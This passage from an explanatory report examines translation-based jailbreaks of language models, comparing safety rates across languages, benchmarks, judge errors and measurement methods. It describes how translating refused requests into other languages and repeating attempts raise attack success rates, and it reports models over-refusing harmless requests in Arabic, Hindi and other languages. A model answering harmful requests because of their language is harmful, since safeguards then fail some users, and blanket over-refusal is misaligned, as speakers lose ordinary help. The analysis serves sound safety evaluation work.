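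Better translation can help the attacker, but it can also make a harmful request easier for the model to recognise. In the formula *a* × *b* × *c* × *d*, better translation into the other language raises *a*, the share of requests that keep their meaning, but may lower *c*, the share of those requests that the model answers instead of refusing. If the other two terms are fixed, the attacker gains only if *a* × *c* rises. Suppose *a* rises from 50% to 90% and *c* was originally 60%. The product was 30%, so the attacker gains if *c* stays above a third.

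How far *c* drops should depend on what the model has learned. If it refuses a request in English because of what the request means, and recognises the same meaning in Zulu, then a perfect Zulu translation should fail about as often as the English original. If its refusals never carried over from English, it will understand the request better and answer it. That seems to have happened with ChatGPT in Bengali in 2023. The model already answers some conversations in English even when it understands every word. For these, better translation brings the attacker closer to the English success rate without making the model more likely to refuse.

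Better translation of the answer back into English, the last term in the formula, helps only the attacker, because the model is not involved in that step.

### Developers' own figures

For more recent models, Anthropic has published the most detailed figures by language. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reports how the model handled harmful and harmless requests in seven languages across 15 topics. The card gives the share of harmful requests that got a harmless response. The table shows the remainder, along with over-refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests. Sonnet 4.5 is an earlier Claude model that Anthropic tested on the same requests.

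| Language | Opus 4.6, harmful answers | Opus 4.6, over-refusals | Sonnet 4.5, harmful answers | Sonnet 4.5, over-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.89% | 0.37% | 1.40% | 0.04% |
| Arabic | 0.13% | 1.09% | 1.81% | 0.07% |
| Hindi | 0.22% | 1.06% | 2.08% | 0.13% |
| French | 0.28% | 0.54% | 1.54% | 0.09% |
| Korean | 0.28% | 0.82% | 2.91% | 0.08% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 0.36% | 0.56% | 2.66% | 0.14% |
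| Russian | 0.39% | 0.35% | 1.96% | 0.06% |

Sonnet 4.5 showed the familiar pattern on a small scale, giving the fewest harmful answers in English and about twice as many in Korean. Opus 4.6 showed the reverse, giving more harmful answers in English than in any other language. In both models, the largest difference between two languages was about 1.5 points or less, so translating a refused request into Korean or Hindi would very rarely help.

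General caution may explain part of the reversal. Opus 4.6 gave the fewest harmful answers in Arabic and Hindi, but it also refused the most harmless requests in those languages, nearly three times as many as in English. A model can close a safety gap by refusing more requests of every kind, but speakers of Arabic and Hindi then get less help with harmless ones. Caution doesn't explain the Russian results, because Opus 4.6 gave fewer than half as many harmful answers in Russian as in English and also refused slightly fewer harmless requests.

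None of the seven languages is low-resource by either of the common criteria. Deng and colleagues would class Arabic, Korean and Hindi as medium-resource and the rest as high-resource, and all seven fall into the top two classes of Joshi and colleagues. Swahili, Zulu, Bengali and Hmong are absent. GPT-4 was already fairly safe in Arabic, Hindi and Mandarin in 2023, so these were never the languages in which translation worked best. Anthropic also uses the results to find and correct problems during training, so it is most likely to notice and fix failures in the languages it tests. It would therefore be unsafe to assume that the results also hold for Zulu.

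The requests were mostly easy. Anthropic describes the test as nearly saturated, meaning that recent models get almost everything right and their scores barely differ. The company built a harder version with 140,000 machine-written requests but ran it only in English.

Later system cards cover the same seven languages but combine them in their main results. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, when a developer uses it without standing instructions, gives harmful answers to 3.7% of harmful requests and refuses 0.09% of harmless ones. For Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, the rates are 5.3% for harmful answers and zero for refusals of harmless requests. On Anthropic's website, where standing instructions precede each conversation, Fable 5.1's rate of harmful answers fell to 0.5%, and it refused 0.34% of harmless requests. None of these figures reflects the effect of the filters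 that Anthropic runs around its models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, describes a slightly higher rate of harmful answers than Opus 5's.

These rates are higher than those of Opus 4.6, but Anthropic changes its tests between releases. It also attributes most of the difference between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to requests about illegal drugs. Pooling the languages hides any gap between them. An average of 5.3% could mean 5.3% in all seven languages, or 2% in six and 25% in the seventh. Nothing suggests that Fable 5.1 has such a gap, but the pooled figure can't rule it out.

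OpenAI reports progress on a different kind of test. It tested GPT-5.6 on conversations from real use, chosen because earlier models had handled them badly, and cautions that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. In its September 2026 overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the new model responds more safely to harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. One would expect both changes if the model had become better at recognising harm, not just more cautious. This makes an improvement in other languages more likely, but OpenAI's claim is about requests in general, and it could be true even if the model still answered requests in Zulu that it refuses in English.

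## The case that translated tests miss local harms

Both sides of this dispute mostly test models on harmful requests first written in English, which other researchers think is too narrow. For many harms there is no English prompt to translate, and the people most exposed to them are ordinary speakers of a language who aren't trying to get round safety training. In South Korea, for example, criminals run frauds based on *jeonse*, a large refundable deposit that tenants can pay a landlord. As Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *XL-SafetyBench*, a set of tests for ten countries, nobody would discover such a fraud by translating generic English prompts. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) describes IndoSafety, a test set whose prompts were written and checked by native speakers. It covers dangers particular to Indonesia, including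 regional separatism, misreadings of the state ideology and supernatural claims.

### A list of harms fixed in advance

Gaikwad, an independent researcher in Bengaluru, India, set out the general argument in September 2026. It began as a response to studies in which automated programs got more harmful answers from models than human testers did, and at lower cost. Gaikwad accepts these results but disagrees with those who concluded from them that human testers were becoming unnecessary.

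The people who build a test decide which harms, attacks and settings it covers. They choose what they know, which at present mostly means English, American and British law, and Western institutions. The test will rarely turn up a harm they didn't include. Automation makes it possible to reword requests endlessly and search each category more thoroughly, but it doesn't reveal missing categories. Finding those usually takes somebody who knows a place where the harm occurs. A model could therefore refuse every request in the test, in a hundred languages, and still mishandle a harm the test doesn't cover.

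Gaikwad gives precedents from cryptography and medicine. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems by their mathematics. When Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines in 1993, he found that almost all of it exploited faulty implementation or human procedure rather than weaknesses in the mathematics. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials from 1977 to 1993, so data on doses and side effects came mostly from men. The tests in both fields were sound for what they covered. These precedents make the argument plausible, but they can't establish how much today's AI safety tests omit.

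One objection is that developers add problems to their lists as they emerge after release. Gaikwad agrees that this helps, but argues that it does so unevenly because the public databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news. Faster corrections make no difference if a victim's report never reaches the developer. As evidence that corrections have worked, Gaikwad compares a recent rate of about 9% with the 79% that Yong and colleagues found in 2023. This is a poor comparison because the 79% combined four languages and came from a different model.

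Gaikwad names three results that would count against the argument. The first is that an automated attacker working from an English-centred list finds local harms as often as local testers do. The second is that the harms English tests miss are spread randomly across languages and countries. The third is that incident reporting picks up harms in other languages as quickly as harms in English. An experiment on the first would test the argument most directly, but Gaikwad ran only a small test of the second.

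The test that excluded song lyrics used the other 75 requests, all from the English test set HarmBench. Llama-3.1-8B received each request in English and in machine translation into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A small classifier labelled 35 of the 375 answers in the other languages unsafe (9.3%), and none of the English answers. If language made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 0.13% of the time. That calculation treats the 375 answers as independent, although they came from the same 75 requests. But even the smallest gap for any one language, five unsafe answers in Tagalog against none in English, would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

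The gap is probably real for this model, but it could come from bad translation or from errors in the classifier's unchecked labels. It is also weak evidence for Gaikwad's argument, because all the requests were translated from English and the test therefore contained no local harms. One would expect the same result if refusal carried over poorly from English. Gaikwad considers the rates a lower bound, because safety filters did much worse on fully localised prompts in UbuntuGuard, a test set for African languages. But that finding is about filters, and a model's own refusals may differ.

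### Global and local harms

Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, had already collected prompts of the kind Gaikwad wants. They paid native speakers of English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino to write 7,419 harmful prompts and to label each harm as global or local. People anywhere would recognise a global harm, such as a request about methods of suicide, while recognising a local harm takes knowledge of a culture or its history. One example of a local harm is a prompt demeaning the Badjao, an indigenous people whom the Philippine education system has left out.

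The writers labelled 34% of the prompts local, from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. The share in English was 42%, as the label also covers harms local to American and British users. The people who write English test sets are more likely to think of those harms.

The researchers then tested whether training on one kind of harm helps with the other. They used an early version of Aya 23, an open multilingual model with eight billion parameters, and six of the eight languages. They had a larger model write several thousand variations on 100 of the human prompts in each language, half of them global and half local. They trained Aya with supervised tuning and then preference training, and GPT-4 judged its answers. The first row of the table is calculated from the reductions the paper reports.

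| Safety examples in training | Harmful answers to local prompts | Reduction | Harmful answers to global prompts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | about 26% | | about 36% | |
| Global only | 10.7% | 59.3% | 12.2% | 66.2% |
| Local only | 7.6% | 71.1% | 8.0% | 77.8% |
| Both | 10.6% | 59.7% | 12.9% | 64.3% |

Training on global harms alone removed more than half of the harmful answers to local prompts, so a developer may not need to list every local harm for a model to handle many of them. This is compatible with Gaikwad's argument, which is about tests, because measuring the improvement required local prompts. The result also doesn't show that training in English would have worked as well, because the global examples were in all six languages. General-purpose examples made up 85% of the training data, so they may account for part of each reduction.

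Training on local examples alone worked best against both local and global harms, and adding global examples made the results worse. Aakanksha and colleagues suggest that the model learns something common to both kinds of harm, but that doesn't explain why adding global examples would make it perform worse. The result comes from one experiment on one small model, and it needs repeating before a developer relies on it.

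The benefit also varied by language. When training included both kinds of example, harmful answers to the human-written prompts fell by 79% in Arabic and 72% in Hindi, but by only 32% in French. In French, harmful answers to local prompts increased.

Before the training, Aya gave harmful answers to a smaller share of the local prompts than of the global ones. This counts against the idea that local harms get through more often, but GPT-4, which judged the answers, may have failed to recognise some of them. In a sample that native speakers also judged, GPT-4 labelled 30.8% of the original model's answers harmful and the native speakers labelled 56.7%. After training, the figures were 14.4% and 30.5%. Both sets of labels show a large improvement, but GPT-4 labelled only about half as many answers harmful as the native speakers did. Aakanksha and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may be particularly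 unreliable on local harms.

### Translated, adapted and native prompts

A test can also include local content without having people write every prompt from scratch. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combines three kinds of material in 45,000 entries across 12 languages. The translated prompts keep the content of their English originals. For the adapted prompts, a language model and then human reviewers also changed names, currencies, idioms and social details to suit the new language. The native material came from online forums, social media and speakers of the language.

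In samples of the prompts that people inspected, direct translation by a language model had an error rate of 71% in Bengali and 36% in Malay. After automated correction and human review, the rates were 12% and 3%. The project's guidelines count an unsuitable name or currency as an error, so the 71% probably includes some sentences with the right meaning. Still, a test set made by machine translation alone could contain many prompts that no Bengali speaker would write.

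Ning and colleagues give each model a vulnerability score, which combines how well it identifies harmful prompts with how it answers them. A lower score means a safer model. GPT-4o scored 15.6 in English, 24.5 in Bengali and 30.5 in Hungarian. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.0 in English, 28.3 in Hungarian and only 5.9 in Thai, where it was also oversensitive to harmless prompts. Hungarian has more web text than Bengali, so the amount of data can't fully explain the differences between languages.

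The paper doesn't separate its results by type of prompt, so readers can't tell from its scores whether native prompts get through more often than translated ones. Its case for native material rests partly on earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that naturally occurring text in a language drew more toxic output than translated text. LinguaSafe also used two automated classifiers to pick out harmful content from its native material, so it could have missed a local harm that neither classifier recognised. Gaikwad describes this kind of omission, which LinguaSafe set out to avoid.

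Few test sets now consist entirely of translations. Mustafa and Wu (2026) reviewed 37 test sets in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*. Two were wholly translated from English, eight were wholly native, two were machine-written and 25 were mixtures. The shortage is in safety tests for low-resource languages. Only seven of the 27 safety sets focus on these languages, compared with nine of the ten sets that test general ability. Researchers evidently know how to collect native material in these languages but have seldom done so for safety tests.

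### Four chatbots in English and Persian

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, looked at what ordinary users might encounter. In March 2026, during the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, it put questions about the war and about Jews to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. ADL's *Lost in Translation*, published that July, reports that the researchers asked each question ten times in each language, for a total of 800 responses. (The report mentions eight questions, which would give only 640. Ten would give 800, and one of its tables cites a tenth.)

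All four chatbots were less willing to identify and reject antisemitism in Persian than in English. When asked whether Iran spreads antisemitism, Gemini nearly always acknowledged this in English but rarely in Persian. Another question used a Persian adjective that ADL translates as "Jewlike". Gemini called the word an antisemitic trope in English, but in Persian it usually discussed national interests and strategy without mentioning antisemitism. The Persian word is a common insult, and ADL suggests that models learn from text in which people use it without comment.

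Other differences had little to do with culture. ChatGPT's English answers contained nearly 300 links, and its Persian answers contained none. Some Persian answers from Gemini and Claude treated a war that had already begun as hypothetical. ADL does not know why. The chatbots may have searched the web more often for English questions, which would explain both the missing links and the outdated facts.

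A test that counts refusals would miss these failures, because most of the questions deserved an answer and the problem was in what the answer contained. But the study can't establish how common the failures are. It reports no rates, and the researchers wrote the questions to fit a conspiracy-minded user. Gemini translated the Persian answers into English, including its own, and a native speaker reviewed only a random sample of 20 and some key passages. ADL also applied what it calls a Western framework for identifying antisemitism. The quoted examples are clear enough to show that the problem exists. *AI Chatbots Consistently Fail to Identify and Reject Antisemitism in Persian* (2026), ADL's press release for the study, goes further and calls the gaps "systemic failures".

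### Native prompts or matched prompts

Native prompts have no matched English version, so they can't by themselves show that a model is less safe in one language than in another. If a model gives harmful answers to 20% of prompts that Yoruba speakers wrote and 5% of prompts that English speakers wrote, it may be worse at refusing in Yoruba, or the Yoruba prompts may be harder to refuse. Aakanksha and colleagues recognised this and built a second test set by translating their English prompts into the other languages, so that every language had the same content. But that set leaves out harms local to speakers of the other languages.

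*XL-SafetyBench* used requests about local harms that a program had disguised to get past safeguards. On average, ten leading models gave unsafe answers to 34.5% of the requests for the United States, 52.8% for South Korea and 57.0% for the United Arab Emirates. Choi and colleagues concede that their study, too, can't separate the effect of language from that of country, because it tested only one language per country.

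Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, partly separated the effects of language and setting by varying each independently. They took 670 requests about security and public safety that named American people, places or institutions, and wrote a second version of each with Korean equivalents. They then gave both versions to 14 models in English and in Korean. When the language was English, the Korean setting lowered the risk score of all 14 models, although the researchers had expected it to get past safeguards attuned to the West.

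Part of the reason may be that testers had refined the original requests in English, mostly against American models, so any change could make them less effective. When Lee and colleagues reduced the requests to one or two plain sentences, five closed models complied less often in Korean than in English, by 4.5 percentage points on average, but five open models complied more often, by 6 points. Plain translation therefore still helped to get round the open models' safety training, even though Korean is a language with a lot of data.

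This design works only for harms that have an equivalent in both countries, so it excludes a fraud based on *jeonse*. Lee and colleagues note that two other Korean studies found the opposite, with local content getting through more often. They attribute one of those results partly to the study's use of new, specifically Korean requests.

A researcher can also start from the local prompt and translate it into English, which keeps the harm the same and changes only the language. Choi and colleagues did something similar with local taboos, such as the Turkish one against throwing away bread. They hid each taboo in an ordinary request and checked whether the model noticed it. The ten leading models recognised 83.2% of the taboos when asked directly, but only 49.9% when they were details in a larger task. For the non-European languages, models noticed more taboos when the prompts were in English,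 so part of their failure was due to the language rather than ignorance of the country. For the European languages, they noticed more in the local language.

Even this comparison needs an English wording that means the same thing. "Jewlike" is a strange and obviously hostile word in English, whereas the Persian adjective is an everyday insult. If a model objects only to the English version, its safeguards may be weaker in Persian, or the hostility may just be easier to recognise in the English word.

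## What a measured gap between languages shows

A gap between the attack success rates in two languages can have several causes at once. A model may answer a translated request because it is weak at refusing anything, because that request is hard to recognise as harmful, or because it handles the language badly. The translator may have lost the word that made the request dangerous. Some models look safe only because they don't understand the requests. The judge may also mislabel answers more often in one language than in the other.

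Similar attack success rates can have different causes. In *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of models that read images as well as text, the rates were lowest in English and Norwegian, probably because the models had thorough safety training in English and were poor at following instructions in Norwegian.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and the test measures that quantity accurately. Published comparisons often fail the first condition. In one, researchers reported that one attack worked on 89% of requests and a rival on 31%, but they had in effect counted the first attack as successful if any of 392 answers was harmful, and had given the rival a single attempt. If each attempt at a request has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, the probability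 that at least one of 392 attempts will get one is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%.

Researchers who test translation can make the same mistake. Yong and colleagues got their 79% by combining four low-resource languages, which gave each request four chances to succeed, compared with one in English. Repetition alone can raise the success rate a lot. Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 unaltered English requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, on a setting that made its answers very random, and got at least one harmful answer to 83% of them. An earlier study had reported 31% for single attempts. Yong and colleagues had set GPT-4 to choose the most probable wording, so repeating the English requests would have changed little in their test, but an attacker need not use that setting.

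### A term for each cause

Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University tried to separate the causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions from the same set of marks, so that pupils who sat a harder paper aren't penalised. In this study, the models are the pupils, the harmful requests are the questions, and a safe answer counts as correct.

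The researchers used the 315 MultiJail requests in English and nine other languages. They tested 16 models from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek), most of them the smaller, cheaper models in their families. They ran each model at up to four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations, and sent every request to each configuration ten times, which produced about 1.9 million responses. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judged the responses.

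Their formula for the probability of a safe answer is

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, and larger numbers come closer to 100%.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | How reliably the model gives safe answers in general |
| δ | How much better or worse this model does in this language than in English |
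| β | How hard the request is to handle safely in English |
| γ | How much harder the language makes every request, for every model |
| τ | How much harder this request is in this language than the other terms predict |
| α | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones |

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition. Suppose α is 1, θ is 2 and β is zero. The model answers the English request safely with probability σ(2), or 0.88. In another language, where γ is 0.3 and τ is 1.2, that probability falls to σ(0.5), or 0.62. The share of unsafe answers therefore rises from 12% to 38%. A success rate would show only this rise, not the separate values of γ and τ.

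The same 38% would result if γ were 1.5 and τ were zero, so that every request became harder, or if δ were −1.5 because this one model was weak in the language. In the original example, fixing whatever is wrong with that one request would close most of the gap, but it would do almost nothing if γ or δ were the cause. The size of the gap also depends on α. With α at 2.72, its average in the data, the original example gives a fall from 99.6% to 80%.

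The responses alone can't determine all these terms. Adding 0.3 to a language's γ and subtracting 0.3 from each of its τ values leaves every prediction unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose the 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages and held their τ values near zero. They also assumed that most other τ values were small. The estimates depend partly on such choices. When they used a reference language other than English, the list of the 100 largest gaps changed, and two lists shared about 55 entries on average.

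The formula has no term for bad translation or a mistaken judge. A single mistranslation affects τ for that request, while consistently clumsy translation in a language affects γ. If the judge is too lenient in Thai, γ for Thai will be too low. The terms therefore help locate a gap, but finding its cause takes further work.

Zhang and colleagues also hid some of the results and tried to predict them. They scored each method by how often it gave a randomly chosen safe answer a higher probability of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing scores 50%. Predictions based only on the language scored 53%. Those based only on the model scored 70%, and adding the language raised this to 71%. The full formula scored 94%, or 89% without τ. For these models, the average gap between languages is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular answer will be safe. The model, the request,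 and how that request fares in that language matter more.

Low-resource languages still had more of these specific gaps. In Javanese, 44% of requests were harder than in English even after allowing for the language's general difficulty. The figure was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. The test did not include languages with even less data, such as Zulu or Hmong, where the language itself might predict more of the difficulty.

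### When models do worst in English

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 of Grok's, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's five. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, which is consistent with earlier studies. Configurations of the same model behave much alike, so the 22 are not independent results. When Zhang and colleagues kept only one configuration of each model, English was the least safe language for six of 16.

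Grok gave harmful answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. With its step-by-step reasoning switched off, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. A speaker of both languages who wanted a harmful answer from Grok would have been more likely to get one by asking in English.

Grok's apparent safety in Bengali doesn't seem to come from a failure to understand the requests. Zhang and colleagues used a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, to check Grok's answers for signs of incomprehension. It flagged 4.0% of the answers in Javanese, 1.8% in Swahili and 0.7% in Bengali. Removing them changed the rates of harmful answers by less than a percentage point. The rate in Javanese, for example, was then 16.1%, against 22.3% in English.

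The check also flagged 0.6% of the English answers, most of them presumably by mistake, so the Bengali figure may be mostly noise. But the check could detect only visible confusion. GPT-4.1-mini was instructed to count every refusal as genuine, even if Grok had understood only one alarming word of the request. The researchers also read 300 pairs of requests and answers from models that did worst in English. The English answers complied in detail and the others were short refusals, which makes widespread confusion less likely.

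Another possible explanation is that some requests, which were written in English, lose their force in translation. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same translations made GPT models less safe. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the test on 3,080 prompts from XSafety, this time with one answer to each. English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, now out of 53, but eight GPT configurations had joined the group and eight of Grok's had left it. The repeat supports the finding that models often do worst in English, but suggests that the result depends on the test as well as the model. XSafety's prompts were also written in English, so the repeat can't rule out an effect of translation.

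Other tests have found reversals. According to *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025), English was the safest of ten languages for open models but one of the least safe for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. In Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, English was the least safe of seven languages.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gives safety scores for 14 models, first for English prompts and then for English and three other languages together. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.49 in English and 0.52 overall, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 to 0.53. The overall score understates the difference between English and the other languages because English makes up a quarter of it. For the other three languages alone, Gemini's score works out at about 0.49, which is 0.16 below its English score rather than 0.12. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 both times. Their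 results on these prompts are reassuring, but a harder test might still reveal a gap between languages.

### Faults in MultiJail

Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers to rate all 945 of MultiJail's Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations, which other native speakers had written. The raters judged 40 of them poor or unintelligible and found noticeable faults in another 66, for a total of 11%. The Bengali version of a request about selling drugs to children was about selling them medicine, and the Chinese version of a request about drugging someone's drink was about secretly drinking it.

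A request about starting a car without its key was mistranslated into Bengali as a request about warming up a car. The mistranslated request had a τ of 8.2, compared with an average of about 0.1 for well-translated requests, and the judge marked more than half of the answers to it unsafe. The test could therefore wrongly count instructions for warming up a car as a failure to refuse.

The same request accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps in the study. This affects Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the gaps are greatest for physical harms such as theft and weapons, and smaller for abstract ones such as discrimination. Among the 100 largest gaps, those involving theft had an average τ of 4.0, but without those seven entries the average would be about 2.1, slightly below the figure for discrimination. Gaps involving weapons averaged 2.7, so the conclusion may still be right, but the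 theft average is poor evidence for it.

MultiJail also contains harmless requests. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English originals (14%) as harmless or mostly harmless. One is about how to stop criminals from using the writer's own credit card details. Both grades that counted as safe on the judge's scale required some kind of refusal, so no grade properly fitted a helpful answer to a harmless question. A model that needlessly refuses such questions in Thai would seem safer in Thai. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same fault in another test set, where nine of ten "harmful" requests about politics could be answered without clearly breaking OpenAI's rules.

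Even an accurate translation can change how threatening a request seems. Native speakers examined 30 requests that had large gaps between languages despite perfect translations, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some referred to American institutions, such as the FBI or Social Security numbers. Others sounded less specific or less menacing in translation. The sample is too small to show how much of the overall gap such mismatches explain.

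### One per cent or 0.9

Zhang and colleagues found that translation quality had almost no relation to τ. The correlation was about −0.10, so quality accounts for about 1% of the variation. Marx and Dunaiski report correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 between translation quality and success in their longer conversations, and conclude that translation quality is the critical factor. The two results measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict.

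Zhang and colleagues compared individual requests. Marx and Dunaiski don't specify what they compared, but they probably used averages of some kind. They can hardly have used individual conversations, because each one either succeeds or fails, and a yes-or-no outcome can't follow a gradual score that closely. If the scores have a bell-shaped distribution, the highest possible correlation is about 0.8. Correlating the published averages for the four African languages gives 0.87 to 0.94, depending on the measure of quality.

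Averaging removes the variation between individual conversations, so the averages can correlate strongly even when translation quality has little influence on any one conversation. With only four languages, a correlation of 0.9 would arise by chance about one time in ten.

Zhang and colleagues' 1% figure also has limits. Since γ absorbs whatever affects a whole language, uniformly bad translation into Javanese would hardly show up in τ. Most MultiJail translations were also good, so the bad ones could explain little of the total variation even if they had large effects where they occurred. The average τ was 0.58 for translations that the native speakers rated poor or worse, and 0.13 for good ones.

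Better translation was correlated with more harmful answers in the African languages, but with slightly fewer in MultiJail. Both results are plausible, because a clearer request is easier for a model to answer and also easier to recognise as harmful. A result for one set of requests may therefore not hold for another.

### Judges that err more in some languages

A judge's mistakes can create a gap or hide one. If *r* is the true rate of harmful answers, *c* is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and *f* is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, then on average

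measured rate = *c* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to compare two models, but it works equally well for two languages. Suppose half of the answers are harmful in each language, and the judge labels 80% of answers correctly in both. In one language, it catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones, so the measured rate of harmful answers is 60%. In the other, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. The measured rates differ by 14 points even though the model is equally safe in both languages.

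The joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran until early 2025 and measured such errors in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports the results for two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Human labellers judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's acceptable. Results in the other languages were mostly slightly worse than in English, and never by more than about 15 points. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in several other languages.

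Human labels and the automated judge's labels differed most in Japanese (18.9% of cases) and Telugu (15.0%), followed by Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). In Swahili, Malay, Cantonese and English they differed in 5% or less. The amount of data available for a language therefore did not predict how well the judge would do. Some of the disagreement was about what counts as a refusal. In French, for example, people and the judge agreed 97% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable.

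Japan's institute published a full breakdown for 400 Japanese answers from each model.

| Japanese answers | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable according to the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Agreement on acceptability | 90% | 95% |
| Refusals according to people | 152 | 224 |
| Refusals according to the judge | 67 | 150 |

The judge never flagged an answer that people had accepted, but it missed about half of the unacceptable answers from the first model and nearly two thirds of those from the second. If a judge caught 90% of harmful answers in English but only 50% in Japanese, a model that gave harmful answers 20% of the time in both languages would have a measured rate of 18% in English and 10% in Japanese. The model would seem safer in Japanese only because the judge missed more harmful answers in that language.

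The agreement rates of 90% and 95% are high partly because most of the answers were acceptable. A judge that accepted everything would have agreed with people 80% of the time on the first model and 92.5% on the second. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.62 and 0.52 for the two Japanese sets. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes the same problem in several languages, with high raw agreement where nearly every label is "safe".

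The judge erred most often when an answer opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In Farsi, it missed refusals unless they came at the beginning. The models often put an explanation first, perhaps because a blunt refusal is impolite in Farsi. A judge that relies on English patterns of refusal will therefore undercount refusals in languages with other conventions.

Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds on a second reading. Farsi and Telugu each had only one annotator. The Japanese annotators could see the judge's labels, which may have led them to agree with it more often and made the judge seem more accurate than it was.

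Other studies report better results. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), the kappa between native speakers and a model judge on whether answers were safe was 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. In *M-GATE* (2026), model judges agreed with people about as well in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, although they were assessing grammar and translation. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports that judges matched human labels more than 85% of the time in most languages but did notably worse in Igbo, so a good result in Hindi doesn't show that the same judge is reliable in Igbo. The Japanese results may partly reflect an older or cheaper judge, since the institutes considered cost when choosing theirs.

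The choice of judge also affects Zhang and colleagues' own figures. One configuration of GPT-4o-mini had a harmful rate of 6.6% with GPT-5.2 as the judge and 9.7% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. This three-point difference is as large as some of the gaps between languages that studies report. Three model judges agreed least in Javanese, which also had the largest number of specific gaps. Across individual requests, Zhang and colleagues found only a weak link between the judges' disagreement and τ, so judge error probably explains few of the gaps, although this test would miss errors that all the judges share.

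### What a sound comparison needs

Researchers should put each request to a model several times in every language. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, one answer per request gave a very noisy estimate of the models' safety, while ten gave a much clearer one. Repetition matters most in low-resource languages, where the real models more often answered the same request safely on one attempt and unsafely on another. Repeating requests also provides the baseline that a conditional bypass rate lacks.

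A comparison must use matching requests across languages and give every model the same ones, or the models' rankings can shift, as Migone's did. Even requests with the same wording may not test the same thing in every country. In the joint exercise, a Canadian annotator assessing Cantonese answers pointed out that T. S. Eliot's poems are out of copyright in Canada, so a request meant to test copyright protection was harmless there.

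Someone who speaks the language has to check the translations. In the Malay version of the joint test, a request to forge handwriting became a request to copy it. A language model used as the translator may also refuse to translate harmful requests. If researchers drop those requests without saying so, the test becomes easier in the languages where translation failed most often.

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, counted such failures. Of 6,820 translations in two of their test sets, 978 failed the first automatic checks, for reasons including refusals and missing text. After repairs, four were still unusable. In later checks on the whole collection, 1.2% of the items examined were still in English despite having passed the earlier checks, and a request left in English would show no gap between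 languages.

Native speakers should also label at least a sample of the answers in every language, without seeing the automated labels or the model's name. This is still uncommon. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used model judges for multilingual evaluation and finds that many relied too heavily on a single judge. The labels need to distinguish refusals from confused or irrelevant answers. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models that read images and text, attacks often worked less well outside English even though the models refused no more often.

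Finally, the test needs harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, in the same languages. Without them, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Al Sahili and colleagues included such requests when they tested two open models in 11 languages besides English. Llama-3.1-8B refused too few harmful requests in the other languages, while Qwen2.5-7B refused too many harmless ones in all 11. If the test had included only harmful requests, Qwen's tendency to refuse too much could have looked like better safety training.

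## Whether refusal is shared across languages inside a model

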